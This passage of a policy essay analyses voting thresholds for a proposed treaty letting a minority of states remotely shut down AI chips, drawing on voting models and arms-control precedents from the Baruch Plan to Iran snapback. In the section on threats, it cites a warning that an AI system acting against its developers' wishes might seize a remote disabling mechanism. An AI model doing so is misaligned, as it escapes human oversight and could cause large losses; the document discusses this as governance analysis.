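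With equal votes, a poorly informed member can sometimes improve the group's decisions by ignoring its own opinion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee of three in which one member is always right and the other two are wrong a third of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right eight times out of nine. If the two weaker members agree to always vote on opposite sides, their votes cancel out and the committee is always right.

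A rule that counts silence as refusal makes it harder for uninformed states to cancel each other out. Suppose that twenty of the forty members have no information and never vote for a shutdown. The threshold of twelve votes, or 30 percent of all members, is then 60 percent of the informed ones. If each informed member recognises a real danger 40 percent of the time, they will reach twelve votes for only about 6 percent of real dangers. Their best threshold would be five if wrongful and missed shutdowns carried equal expected harm. A treaty with many uninformed members might therefore work better with a threshold below 30 percent, although that would make it even easier for a small bloc to abuse the switch.

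### When a vote matters only if it is decisive

These calculations assume that each state votes according to its own evidence, but even a state with no selfish motive may have reason not to. Its vote makes a difference only when the others are one vote short of the threshold, so it should consider what that situation would imply about the project. In 1996, Austen-Smith and Banks raised this problem for votes among people with a common goal, and in 1998 Feddersen and Pesendorfer followed by comparing voting rules.

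Under unanimity, a state's vote can cause a shutdown only if the other 39 have already voted for one. A government that saw no danger might reasonably conclude that 39 others were unlikely to be wrong, and vote with them. If every government reasoned this way, unanimity would give much less protection against mistakes than it seems to.

Under a 12-vote rule, a state's vote is decisive when eleven others have voted for a shutdown and 28 have refused. If states recognise danger 40 percent of the time and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time, that pattern is 49 times more likely when the project is dangerous than when it is harmless. A state whose own impression is that the project is harmless would still find the evidence 33 to 1 in favour of danger. If it considered a wrongful shutdown and a missed danger equally bad, it should vote for a shutdown despite that impression. If states instead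 judge both dangerous and harmless projects correctly 70 percent of the time, the same pattern strongly suggests a false alarm, and even a worried state should vote against a shutdown.

In both examples, strategic voting counteracts a badly chosen threshold. Calm states join in when the threshold is too high for the quality of the evidence, and worried states hold back when it is too low. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove that honest voting is rational only when the threshold is the best one available. Their 2007 paper shows that the best threshold is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in some mixture, which is useful for anyone drafting a treaty. This result can fail if members have varying degrees of confidence, as real governments do, and choose how sure they must be before they vote.

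To reason like this, a government would need to know a good deal about the other governments' accuracy, and few would trust the calculation. A preliminary vote is a simpler remedy, since members could see how many others share their concern before committing. Laslier and Weibull find that this works if members have similar priorities, but that members with extreme views may hide their evidence to influence the rest. They also find that publishing each member's vote afterwards can encourage honesty, if members care about having been right. With an off-switch, however, the project's owner could also use the published votes to decide whom to punish.

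### Threats and payments

An abusive coalition may be able to get what it wants just by threatening a shutdown. Twelve states could tell the owner of a large data centre that they will stop its chips unless it shares technology, drops a tariff or pays them. If they have few chips of their own and can target a single site, carrying out the threat would do them little harm. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar risk when members can withhold signatures that everyone's chips need.

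The price of the hardware sets a lower limit on what the owner would lose in a shutdown. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3.1 billion. Spread over a five-year life, that is about $1.7 million for every idle day, or $51 million for a month. Lost customers would add to this, and the greatest harm to a government might be falling behind a rival. If twelve states can keep the chips off indefinitely, they can demand almost as much as the whole project is worth to turn them back on.

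Buying off one group of twelve states would give the owner limited protection, because the 27 other members could form two more such groups. To be safe, the owner would have to keep at least 28 of the other 39 states from voting against it, compared with 19 under a simple majority. A low threshold therefore makes extortion easier to begin, and paying is less likely to end it. A rich owner that did buy off 28 states would also be protected from a shutdown if its project were dangerous.

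Diplomats can threaten a shutdown for gain in private, without a vote that anyone could review. A treaty should therefore prohibit these threats as well as shutdowns ordered for gain. A private threat would be hard to prove, but the victim would have a strong motive to keep a record and publish it.

Outsiders could also cause a wrongful shutdown. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might take control of a remote disabling mechanism. This could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger human life. The trigger threshold gives some protection if one state's key is stolen, but none if attackers exploit a flaw in the chips.

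### Reasons and evidence

A treaty could require states to base every shutdown order on a reason from an agreed list, such as a training run above the legal limit or an unexplained refusal to admit inspectors. All twelve states should have to support the same reason. Otherwise, four might suspect an illegal training run, four a hidden data centre and four a cyberweapon, and the project would stop even though no more than four states supported any one accusation.

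A state can easily give reasons for a shutdown when the evidence is public. When the evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted message, the state might prefer to let a project continue rather than reveal how it knows about it. A requirement to give reasons is also hard to build into chips. A state that refuses to sign a licence does not have to send the chip a reason, so twelve states could cause a shutdown without giving any. A central licensing office could insist on a properly written order.

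An independent panel could review the evidence for a shutdown a few days after the chips stop. This would halt some harmless projects for those few days, but requiring the panel's approval first would create another body that could shield a project, and a 28-hour training run might finish before the panel met. The panel would need access to the site and technical staff who understand AI training. An owner who refused access would give the other member states a reason for suspicion.

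*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to let reviewers and voters check a run whose details the developer wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a run had stayed below a limit. The paper treats this as a subject for research, and the proofs would help only with claims precise enough to check by computer.

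Sharing evidence makes each state's judgement better but less independent. If one government circulates a convincing forgery, twelve states may all believe it. Twelve votes based on the same source are about as reliable as one vote, so reviewers should check how many separate sources support an accusation.

### Shutdowns that expire

The most useful safeguard is probably a time limit. For example, twelve states might be able to stop a project for thirty days, after which the chips would restart unless a majority voted to keep them off. A mistake would then delay the project by a month, and a coalition trying to extort money could threaten only a month's delay. Shorter shutdowns also justify a lower threshold because they do less harm when they are wrongful. If each state recognizes 40 percent of real dangers and raises false alarms 10 percent of the time, the best threshold falls by one vote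 each time the harm from a wrongful shutdown falls by a factor of six.

The higher bar for renewal also fits the voting models. At first the evidence may be thin and most states may have missed it, so a minority should be able to act. A month of inspections should make states better at recognising both danger and its absence. Laslier and Weibull find that simple majority rule is best for large groups that are equally accurate in both situations, even if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

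A time limit again lets a majority shield a dangerous project. If 25 of the forty states want to protect one, the other fifteen can delay it by thirty days but can't stop it. A run with 28 hours left when it was shut down would finish on the thirty-second day. The owner might also use the month to look for a way around the off-switch. A time limit therefore gives up much of the 2026 proposal's purpose in return for protection against abuse.

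Members would also have to stop the same twelve states from ordering a new shutdown every thirty days. If each state could support only one order a year against the same project, forty members could form at most three groups of twelve, and the project would lose no more than ninety days a year. But a state that had already supported an order could not support another that year if new evidence emerged. An exception for new evidence would solve this, but members would then argue about what counts as new.

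Licences make a time limit on shutdowns hard to enforce, because the chips stay off for as long as twelve states refuse to sign, even if the treaty limits shutdowns to thirty days. The members would need a second key for restarts, which might require only 21 signatures. But if the chips accepted that key at any time, 21 states could use it on the first day, so stopping a project would take twenty refusals instead of twelve.

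The restart key would therefore have to remain unusable until the thirty days had passed. Engineers might adapt the clock that Aarne and Petrie include in each flexHEG device so that it measures how long the device has been without a licence. Alternatively, the members could keep the restart key in a tamper-resistant machine that waits before signing. The owner would have a reason to tamper with either clock, because making it run fast would shorten the wait.

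### Who may turn the chips back on

The members must also decide what happens if they cannot agree after the first thirty days. With forty members, they could choose among these restart rules:

| Restart rule | States needed to keep the chips off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Off until fewer than twelve states object | 12 | A small bloc can keep a harmless project off indefinitely |
| On unless a majority votes to extend | 21 | Twenty states can protect a dangerous project by not voting |
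| Off unless a majority votes to restart | 20 | Absent states help to keep a harmless project off |
| On when inspectors approve | None | Inspectors may make mistakes or come under pressure |

The two majority rules differ by only one vote when every state takes part, but they can produce opposite results when some don't vote. If 15 states want the chips off, 15 want them on and ten don't vote, the chips restart under a rule that requires a majority to extend the shutdown but stay off under one that requires a majority to restart them. Many governments would rather not take sides between powerful countries, so the choice of rule could decide most disputed cases.

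A reasonable compromise would restart the chips by default, but only if the owner had let inspectors in. An innocent owner could then end the shutdown by cooperating, and a guilty one could not wait for it to expire. Inspections would reveal some commercial or military secrets, and accusers might order a shutdown mainly to see them. The treaty could reduce that temptation by letting only neutral inspectors see the details.

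A state caught breaking the rules might need to do more before the others agreed to a restart. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could accept unusually intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. They think this would be especially hard if the violation involved a secret data centre, because finding one makes people wonder whether there are others.

The 2026 proposal mentions remote shutdown as well as destruction mechanisms installed in advance at major sites. A restart rule can't help once the members have destroyed the chips. Mistakenly shutting down 100,000 H100s for a month wastes about $51 million of hardware time, while mistakenly destroying them wastes the full $3.1 billion. Under the voting models, destruction would require much stronger evidence than a temporary shutdown, so the two should not share a threshold.

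### Limiting what a shutdown stops

Graded measures reduce the harm from a mistake by starting with a mild restriction. Members might first block new training runs above a certain size, then all training at the site, and finally all use of its chips. Each step could require more votes. However, a mild first step warns the owner, who may copy the model elsewhere or finish the dangerous part of the work before the next vote. The treaty would need to let members skip steps in an emergency, but a coalition acting in bad faith would claim that every case was an emergency.

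Exempting hospitals, payment systems and other civilian services would protect people uninvolved in the dispute, but it would also reduce a coalition's leverage. A baseline ruleset could implement the exemption on suitable hardware. But the 2026 proposal points out that a growing share of AI capability comes from running models longer or in greater numbers after training. A government could use thousands of copies of an approved model for work that the approvers hadn't anticipated. The exemption would be safest if it covered particular services with a fixed amount of compute, although inspectors would have to check that owners didn't exceed that amount.

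Aarne and Petrie also recommend limits on the whole system. Member states would commit, perhaps in national law or even in their constitutions, to using it only against real threats to international security. Enforcement features would go only into specialised AI chips, never into personal devices. A constitutional limit would be hard for a later government to remove, but it would restrain only countries whose courts can overrule the government on security.

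### Penalties and compensation

A state that orders a shutdown in bad faith could lose its vote for some years or have to compensate the owner. If twelve states split the cost of idling the cluster of 100,000 chips for a month, each would pay about $4.3 million. That might make a small country hesitate, but it would be trivial to a major power that wanted to delay a rival.

Penalties also discourage honest warnings. Suppose that fear of punishment for a mistake reduced the share of states willing to act on a real danger from 40 percent to 30 percent. The chance that a 12-vote rule would stop the project would fall from 93 percent to 56 percent. States that already fear retaliation from the owner would be hesitant even without penalties.

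The treaty could punish forged evidence, demands for payment and repeated orders on the same refuted grounds, while leaving honest mistakes unpunished. A common fund could compensate the owners of harmless projects, so that no state would have to pay for its own mistakes. Members would need to limit claims, because an owner with idle chips might otherwise try to provoke a shutdown to collect compensation.

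Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of excluding from a vote any country that would ignore the result. In their example, five nations are deciding on a geoengineering project, and one intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. Its vote would bind the other four but not itself. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the off-switch would be in the same position, so if the tampering is proven, it should lose its vote on other countries' projects. Under a licence system, the members would also have to replace the key shares, because otherwise the excluded state's missing signature would count towards every shutdown.

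## Voting rules in arms control and collective security

In 1946 governments argued about whether a state should be able to use its vote to protect its own atomic bomb project. Since then they have agreed on many rules for opening inquiries, sending inspectors and punishing violators. None of these rules controls anything as fast as an off-switch, but their history shows how many votes governments have been willing to require and how often states act when they have enough votes.

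### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American position on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security and license the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

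Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five kinds of violation, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants, or running a dangerous project without a licence. He expected violations to be easy to recognise, because only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work. The AI treaty drafts that prohibit large training runs from the outset rely on similar reasoning.

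Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed. Baruch asked for an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that he thought there would be too little time for a long debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He did not specify who would decide that a violation had occurred, or by how many votes.

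Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. The Commission still approved a report containing the ban on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Under its plan, the authority would notify the treaty's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council of any serious violation. A grave violation might also give states a right of self-defence, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Removing the veto would therefore not have ruled out states attacking a violator on their own judgement, much as they would under MAIM.

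A cable sent that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), summarises the objections of the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko. He argued that the report did not place atomic control clearly within the Security Council system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. Ten votes out of twelve could not overcome these objections, because the Soviet Union would have had to agree to give up its own veto. The General Assembly endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948. Less than a year later, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

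### The Security Council and its veto

The rule that Baruch wanted to change still applies. The Security Council has fifteen members, and Article 27 of the Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces, requires nine votes for any decision. On anything other than procedure, a proposal also fails if any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) votes against it. One permanent member can therefore block sanctions by voting against them, and any seven members can block them by voting against or abstaining. A permanent member's abstention is not a veto, but it does not count towards the nine.

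A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto action against itself.

The founders of the UN Security Council chose the number of votes required by considering which coalitions it would empower. The Council originally had eleven members. Britain and China wanted a two-thirds majority, while the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a simple one, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. Britain pointed out that under a simple majority the five permanent members would need only one other vote, which would give the elected members little influence. The founders compromised on seven votes. Since the Council was enlarged in the 1960s, the permanent members have needed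 the votes of at least four elected members.

The war in Syria showed how much protection a single veto can give. Russia vetoed more than fifteen resolutions on Syria between 2011 and 2023, and China joined it in several. In February 2017, nine members voted for sanctions over the use of chemical weapons, enough to pass the resolution if Russia and China had not vetoed it.

Russia also used its veto to end an investigation it had earlier supported. In 2015 the Council unanimously created a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Council had to vote to renew the team's mandate, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed even a final thirty-day extension that twelve members supported, so the team closed. According to Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, one veto similarly ended the UN mission in Western Sahara in 2026, after 35 years.

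These mandates resemble operating licences because they lapse unless enough states agree to renew them. An expiry date lets one permanent member stop something the Council has already started. In the Syrian case this protected the suspected violator, because it stopped the investigation. With chips, a refusal to renew would stop the suspected project. An expiry date therefore makes shielding easier when it applies to the response, and harder when it applies to the dangerous activity.

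### Taking a blocked question to the General Assembly

In 1950, after the permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed over military action in Korea, the General Assembly adopted the *Uniting for peace* resolution. It allows the Assembly to meet in an emergency session within 24 hours if a veto has prevented the Council from acting. Originally, any seven Council members or a majority of UN members could request the session. The Council threshold is now nine members, and no permanent member can veto the request.

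The UN General Assembly can recommend measures up to and including armed force, but it cannot order states to take them. United Nations University counts eleven emergency special sessions of the Assembly. The eleventh began in February 2022, three days after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Nearly three-quarters of the UN's members supported the demand, but Russia continued the war.

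Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of every veto to debate it. This is an extremely low threshold, since the state that casts the veto triggers the debate. The Assembly held one such debate on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the Assembly's president acknowledged that the procedure could not replace effective action by the Council. The procedure makes a government explain its veto in public, which may embarrass it, but does not overturn the veto.

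### Chemical inspections that one state can start

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the lowest thresholds in arms control. Any one member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The text of the relevant article, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to the organisation's Director-General.
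2. The Director-General checks that the request meets the formal requirements. If it does, preparations begin.
3. The Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention.
4. The accused state receives the request at least twelve hours before the inspectors arrive at the border.
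5. Afterwards the Council reviews whether anyone violated the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

This is reverse voting, which trade, energy and European Union rules also use. The Council has 41 members, and 31 must vote to stop an inspection, so it goes ahead if eleven do not. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both are on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to stop it. To block an inspection, the accused government would need to win the active support of most of the world's regions within half a day.

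No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. Members did not use the procedure even during the chemical attacks in Syria, when the OPCW relied on a fact-finding mission it set up in 2014. The voting rule can't explain this, because a state needs nobody else's vote. More likely reasons are that an accuser has to reveal some of its evidence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can face a demand for an inspection in return. The accused can also negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, which leaves time to remove evidence.

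A more favourable reading of the record is that routine inspections and private talks resolved most suspicions, and that the possibility of a challenge deterred some violations. But the record is poor evidence for the hope in the 2026 proposal that a low threshold will make states willing to intervene. If governments hesitate to request an inspection they can start alone, they may hesitate even more to order a shutdown that needs eleven partners and does the target much more damage.

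### How the OPCW suspended Syria

After Russia's vetoes in 2017, other states took the question of chemical attacks in Syria to the OPCW's conference of all member states, where no state has a veto. A third of the members can call a special session, and supporters of an investigation did so in June 2018. The conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks.

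In April 2020 the resulting team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way.

The decision required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, or 68 of 102, and it received 87. The organisation had 193 members, so the 87 supporters were 45 percent of the membership, and the 68 votes needed were 35 percent. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the decision would have needed 129 votes and failed by 42.

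This is the best historical support for the 2026 proposal's concern about states that decline to act. Most of Syria's potential protectors abstained rather than vote in its favour. Their abstentions did not block the suspension because the rule ignored them, but they would have protected Syria under a rule based on total membership. The suspension still came four years after the attacks, and it took away only Syria's voice in the organisation, without giving inspectors any power to enter a site or destroy a weapon.

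### Inspections under the Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 makes inspections harder to start. Any member may request one, but 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve it, according to the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), so 22 members can block an inspection. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised the number late in the talks to satisfy China. Thirty is still fewer than the 34 votes that the Council needs for most other important decisions.

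The Council must decide within 96 hours, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. These deadlines are reasonable for a nuclear explosion, because aftershocks and traces of radioactive gas can remain detectable for weeks. They would be much too slow for a prohibited training run of 28 hours, because a developer could complete three such runs before the Council had to vote.

The voting rules change after the inspection begins. Within 25 days of the approval, the inspectors send a progress report, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. If the inspectors later recommend ending it, it ends unless 34 members vote within 72 hours to continue. Supporters therefore need a majority to start an inspection and a larger one to continue it against the inspectors' recommendation, while opponents need a majority to stop it early.

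The last of these rules would be useful for restarting chips. If inspectors cleared a project, it could restart unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep it off. With forty members, keeping it off would take 27 votes, so the twelve that ordered the shutdown could not prolong it alone. A two-thirds majority could still overrule inspectors who had been careless or had given in to pressure.

The treaty also contains the most detailed penalties for abuse. If the Council rejects a request or stops an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it may do any of the following:

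- make the accusing state pay for the preparations
- suspend that state's right to request inspections
- suspend its right to serve on the Council

A state that makes an honest mistake faces none of these penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder provision, under which its Council considers whether an abusive accuser should pay some of the costs. Under the Test-Ban Treaty, the decision to punish appears to need the usual 34 votes, so 18 members could protect an ally that made a malicious request. The 2026 proposal would face the same problem if the members that ordered an abusive shutdown could also vote on whether to punish it.

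Nobody knows how well the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rules for overcoming obstruction work, because they have never operated. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, which effectively gives each of them a veto over the whole treaty. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### The IAEA and Iran

The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a state to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear inspection agreement. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast, and no member has a veto. When eight members abstain, as they did in the most recent vote on Iran, and one doesn't vote, fourteen votes (40 percent of the Board) are enough.

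A referral can have serious consequences. In 2006 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council because the country had not cooperated with an inquiry into activities that it had not declared. The Council then required Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The permanent members agreed with one another at the time.

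They did not agree the next time, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The timing does not show that the vote caused the attack, which must have taken much longer to prepare. But the strikes ended the inspections that the Board was trying to enforce. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency and has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

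A further resolution on 10 June 2026 demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). (The Arms Control Association dates the finding of non-compliance to that month, and may have this second resolution in mind.) The Board made the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. Russia and China then joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because both countries have a veto.

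At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Seventeen months after the first strikes, inspectors had not returned to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement and that safe access to the damaged sites is impossible.

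In this case a majority could accuse Iran, but the accusation went to a body where two of Iran's partners could block any penalty. States with bombers attacked without a vote, making it harder to find out what Iran had. An off-switch that a minority of states could trigger is meant to give them an option between passing a resolution they can't enforce and using military force without a vote.

### A punishment that one state could trigger

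Sanctions on Iran are the closest precedent for a coercive measure with a low threshold. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously breaking it. The sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the suspension.

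This reversed the effect of the veto. A permanent member that wanted to protect Iran could not veto the return of sanctions, because restoring them required no vote. It needed nine votes for a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution. One accusing state, backed by one permanent member, could therefore restore sanctions on a country of about 90 million people.

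Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes out of fifteen on 19 September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October. A deadline like this gives the accusers a reason to act before it passes, even if talks might succeed with more time.

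Participants also had to settle who could trigger snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use it in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this argument, and the attempt failed. A treaty for AI chips should state whether a member that has suspended its participation, or announced that it will leave, can still vote for a shutdown.

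Snapback shows that major powers will sometimes accept a minority trigger for a severe penalty. The whole Council approved the procedure in 2015, and Iran accepted the deal that included it. But the permanent members took little risk by agreeing to it, since the sanctions could fall only on Iran. Under the 2026 proposal, the United States and China would have to expose their own chips to the same kind of trigger.

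The aftermath is also less encouraging than the vote. China and Russia couldn't prevent the return of sanctions on Iran, so they obstructed enforcement by refusing to recognise the sanctions and, in 2026, vetoing the panel of experts. An off-switch would be harder to obstruct in this way because the chips would stop by themselves, provided that the states concerned had installed it and not tampered with it.

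### Conferences that a third of the members can call

Two nuclear treaties have thresholds close to thirty percent, but these only let a minority of members start a discussion. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. If one-third of its members ask for a conference to consider an amendment, the governments that administer the treaty must hold one. An amendment then needs the approval of a majority of all members, including the United States, Britain and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor.

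In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. More than a third of the members supported their request for a conference, which met in New York in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and either could have vetoed it. The delegates didn't vote on the amendment but decided, by 74 to 2 with 19 abstentions, to ask the conference's president to continue consultations and reconvene the conference at a suitable time, which never happened.

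The minority had forced two nuclear powers to defend their tests in public. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva three years later, though probably more because the Cold War had ended than because of the conference. The resulting 1996 treaty gives a minority less power to pursue amendments. A majority of members must agree to call an amendment conference, and a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

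The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, also requires a conference to consider amendments if a third of its members (64 of about 190) request one. An amendment must then win a majority that includes all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every member with a seat on the IAEA Board. No group has ever called such a conference. The effort would be hard to justify when dozens of states could each block the result.

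### The rules side by side

The table gives the votes needed under each rule. "Votes to stop" means the number of refusals needed to prevent an action from starting, unless the entry describes a vote to halt an action already under way.

| Rule | Who may start | Votes to start | Votes to stop | Time allowed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never took effect) | Not specified | Not specified | No veto | As quickly as possible | Penalties fixed in the treaty |
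| Security Council sanctions or force | Any Council member | 9 of 15 | 7 refusals or one veto | No limit | Binding sanctions or military action |
| Uniting for Peace | Council members or UN members | 9 of 15, or 97 of 193 | 7 Council refusals and 97 UN refusals | 24 hours to meet | Debate and recommendations |
| Assembly debate after a veto | Nobody; it is automatic | None | None | 10 working days | Debate |
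| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member | 1 | 31 of 41 vote to halt it | 12 hours to halt it | Inspection |
| OPCW special session | Any member with support | One-third of members | More than two-thirds refuse | 30 days to meet | Debate and decisions |
| OPCW suspension of rights | The conference | Two-thirds of votes cast | More than one-third of votes cast | No limit | Loss of vote and office |
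| Test-Ban Treaty inspection (not in force) | Any member | 30 of 51 | 22 refusals; later, 26 vote to halt it | 96 hours to decide | Inspection |
| IAEA referral | The Board | Majority of votes cast | Half of votes cast | No limit | Report to the Security Council |
| Iran snapback, 2015 to 2025 | Any participant in the deal | 1 | 9 of 15 vote for relief, with no veto | 30 days to halt it | Return of UN sanctions |
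| Amendment conference, Partial Test Ban Treaty | Any member with support | One-third of members | More than two-thirds refuse | No limit | Conference; three states can veto the amendment |
| Amendment conference, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any member with support | One-third of members | More than two-thirds refuse | No limit | Conference; dozens of states can veto the amendment |
| Proposed off-switch, 40 members | Any member with support | 12 | 29 refusals | Not specified | Shutdown of AI chips |

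Under most of the rules, one state or a third of the states can open an inquiry or call a meeting, but coercing a government requires a large majority or the consent of the great powers. Members probably don't mind giving others the power to start an inquiry because a mistaken one does little harm and a state can usually survive it.

The pattern has exceptions. Under the Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection requires the support of 59 percent of the Council, even though it is only an inquiry. Governments evidently did not consider it a minor intrusion to let foreigners search their nuclear test sites. Snapback, by contrast, let a single state restore sanctions on Iran. The threshold seems to depend on how much the states writing the rule expect to suffer from it themselves. The nuclear powers accepted a low threshold for punishing Iran but insisted on a higher one for inspections that could take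 place on their own land.

If that explanation is right, a minority trigger would be hard to negotiate, because the countries with the most AI chips would be writing a rule that could be used against them. They might accept a low threshold for shutdowns in other countries, as they did with snapback, but then the off-switch would not cover the largest projects.

### How far a thirty percent rule departs from the pattern

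Under a thirty percent rule, any five of the Security Council's fifteen members could pass a resolution, and no member would have a veto. The 2017 resolution on Syria would have passed with four votes to spare. Russia and China could have imposed sanctions on the United States whenever three other members supported them. The four states that voted in September 2025 to continue Iran's sanctions relief were one short of five. It is hard to imagine any permanent member agreeing to this rule, and a shutdown of its AI chips could hurt it as much as many sanctions would.

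The gap between the proposed rule and the OPCW's is much smaller than it appears from the formal rules. In the Syria vote, two-thirds of the votes cast came to 68, or 35 percent of the membership, and a 30 percent threshold would have required 58. The rules differ more in how much opponents can do. Each vote against raises the number needed in favour by two under the OPCW's rule, but has no more effect than an absence under the proposed one.

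A treaty could combine the two rules by requiring at least twelve votes for a shutdown and at least twice as many votes for it as against it. Twelve supporters would then succeed if no more than six members voted against them, however many abstained. States that wanted to shield a project would have to vote openly against the shutdown, which most of Syria's friends were unwilling to do. Seven opposing votes would stop a coalition of twelve from ordering an abusive shutdown.

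But this would also help a determined bloc. Seven open opponents could stop twelve supporters, who would need two more votes to win. The combined rule therefore protects against reluctance, but a strong alliance could still block a shutdown. If 25 members voted against one, the remaining 15 could not order it. The rule would also need a central office to count the votes, because under a licence system silence has the same effect as a vote for shutdown.

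A time limit on shutdowns would also bring the off-switch closer to existing practice, if inspectors visited the site during the pause. Governments have accepted low voting thresholds for inquiries before, and would probably agree to temporary shutdowns more readily than to indefinite ones. The pause would still cost the owner more than an ordinary inspection.

Existing treaties also differ from the Security Council on whether the accused state may vote. Both inspection treaties exclude the accused state and the accuser. An off-switch treaty could exclude the accused, but not the accusers, because their votes order the shutdown. With forty members, this would leave 39 voters, and a threshold of twelve would still be about thirty percent. The exclusion would make little difference, because the accused state's vote would otherwise be only one of the 29 refusals needed to block a shutdown. It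 would matter more if the chips needed signed licences to keep running, because the accused state could otherwise sign for itself and would need one fewer signature from other states.

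## Minority triggers and reverse voting in other institutions

Parliaments and courts have long let minorities start certain procedures. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) collects examples, most of them American. One-fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote, which records how each member voted. Sixteen senators can petition for a vote on ending a debate. In some states, a fixed share of voters can make an elected official face a recall election. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that such rules make a majority accountable, because it has to publicly address a question it would rather avoid. The majority can still win when the question comes to a vote.

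In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) quotes Vermeule's definition of a submajority rule as one that lets a fixed minority change the status quo, not merely block a change, however the other members vote. Ekeli also reports Vermeule's finding that institutions rarely or never use such rules for final decisions, such as passing a law. The thirty percent off-switch would be an exception, since the minority's vote would itself stop the chips.

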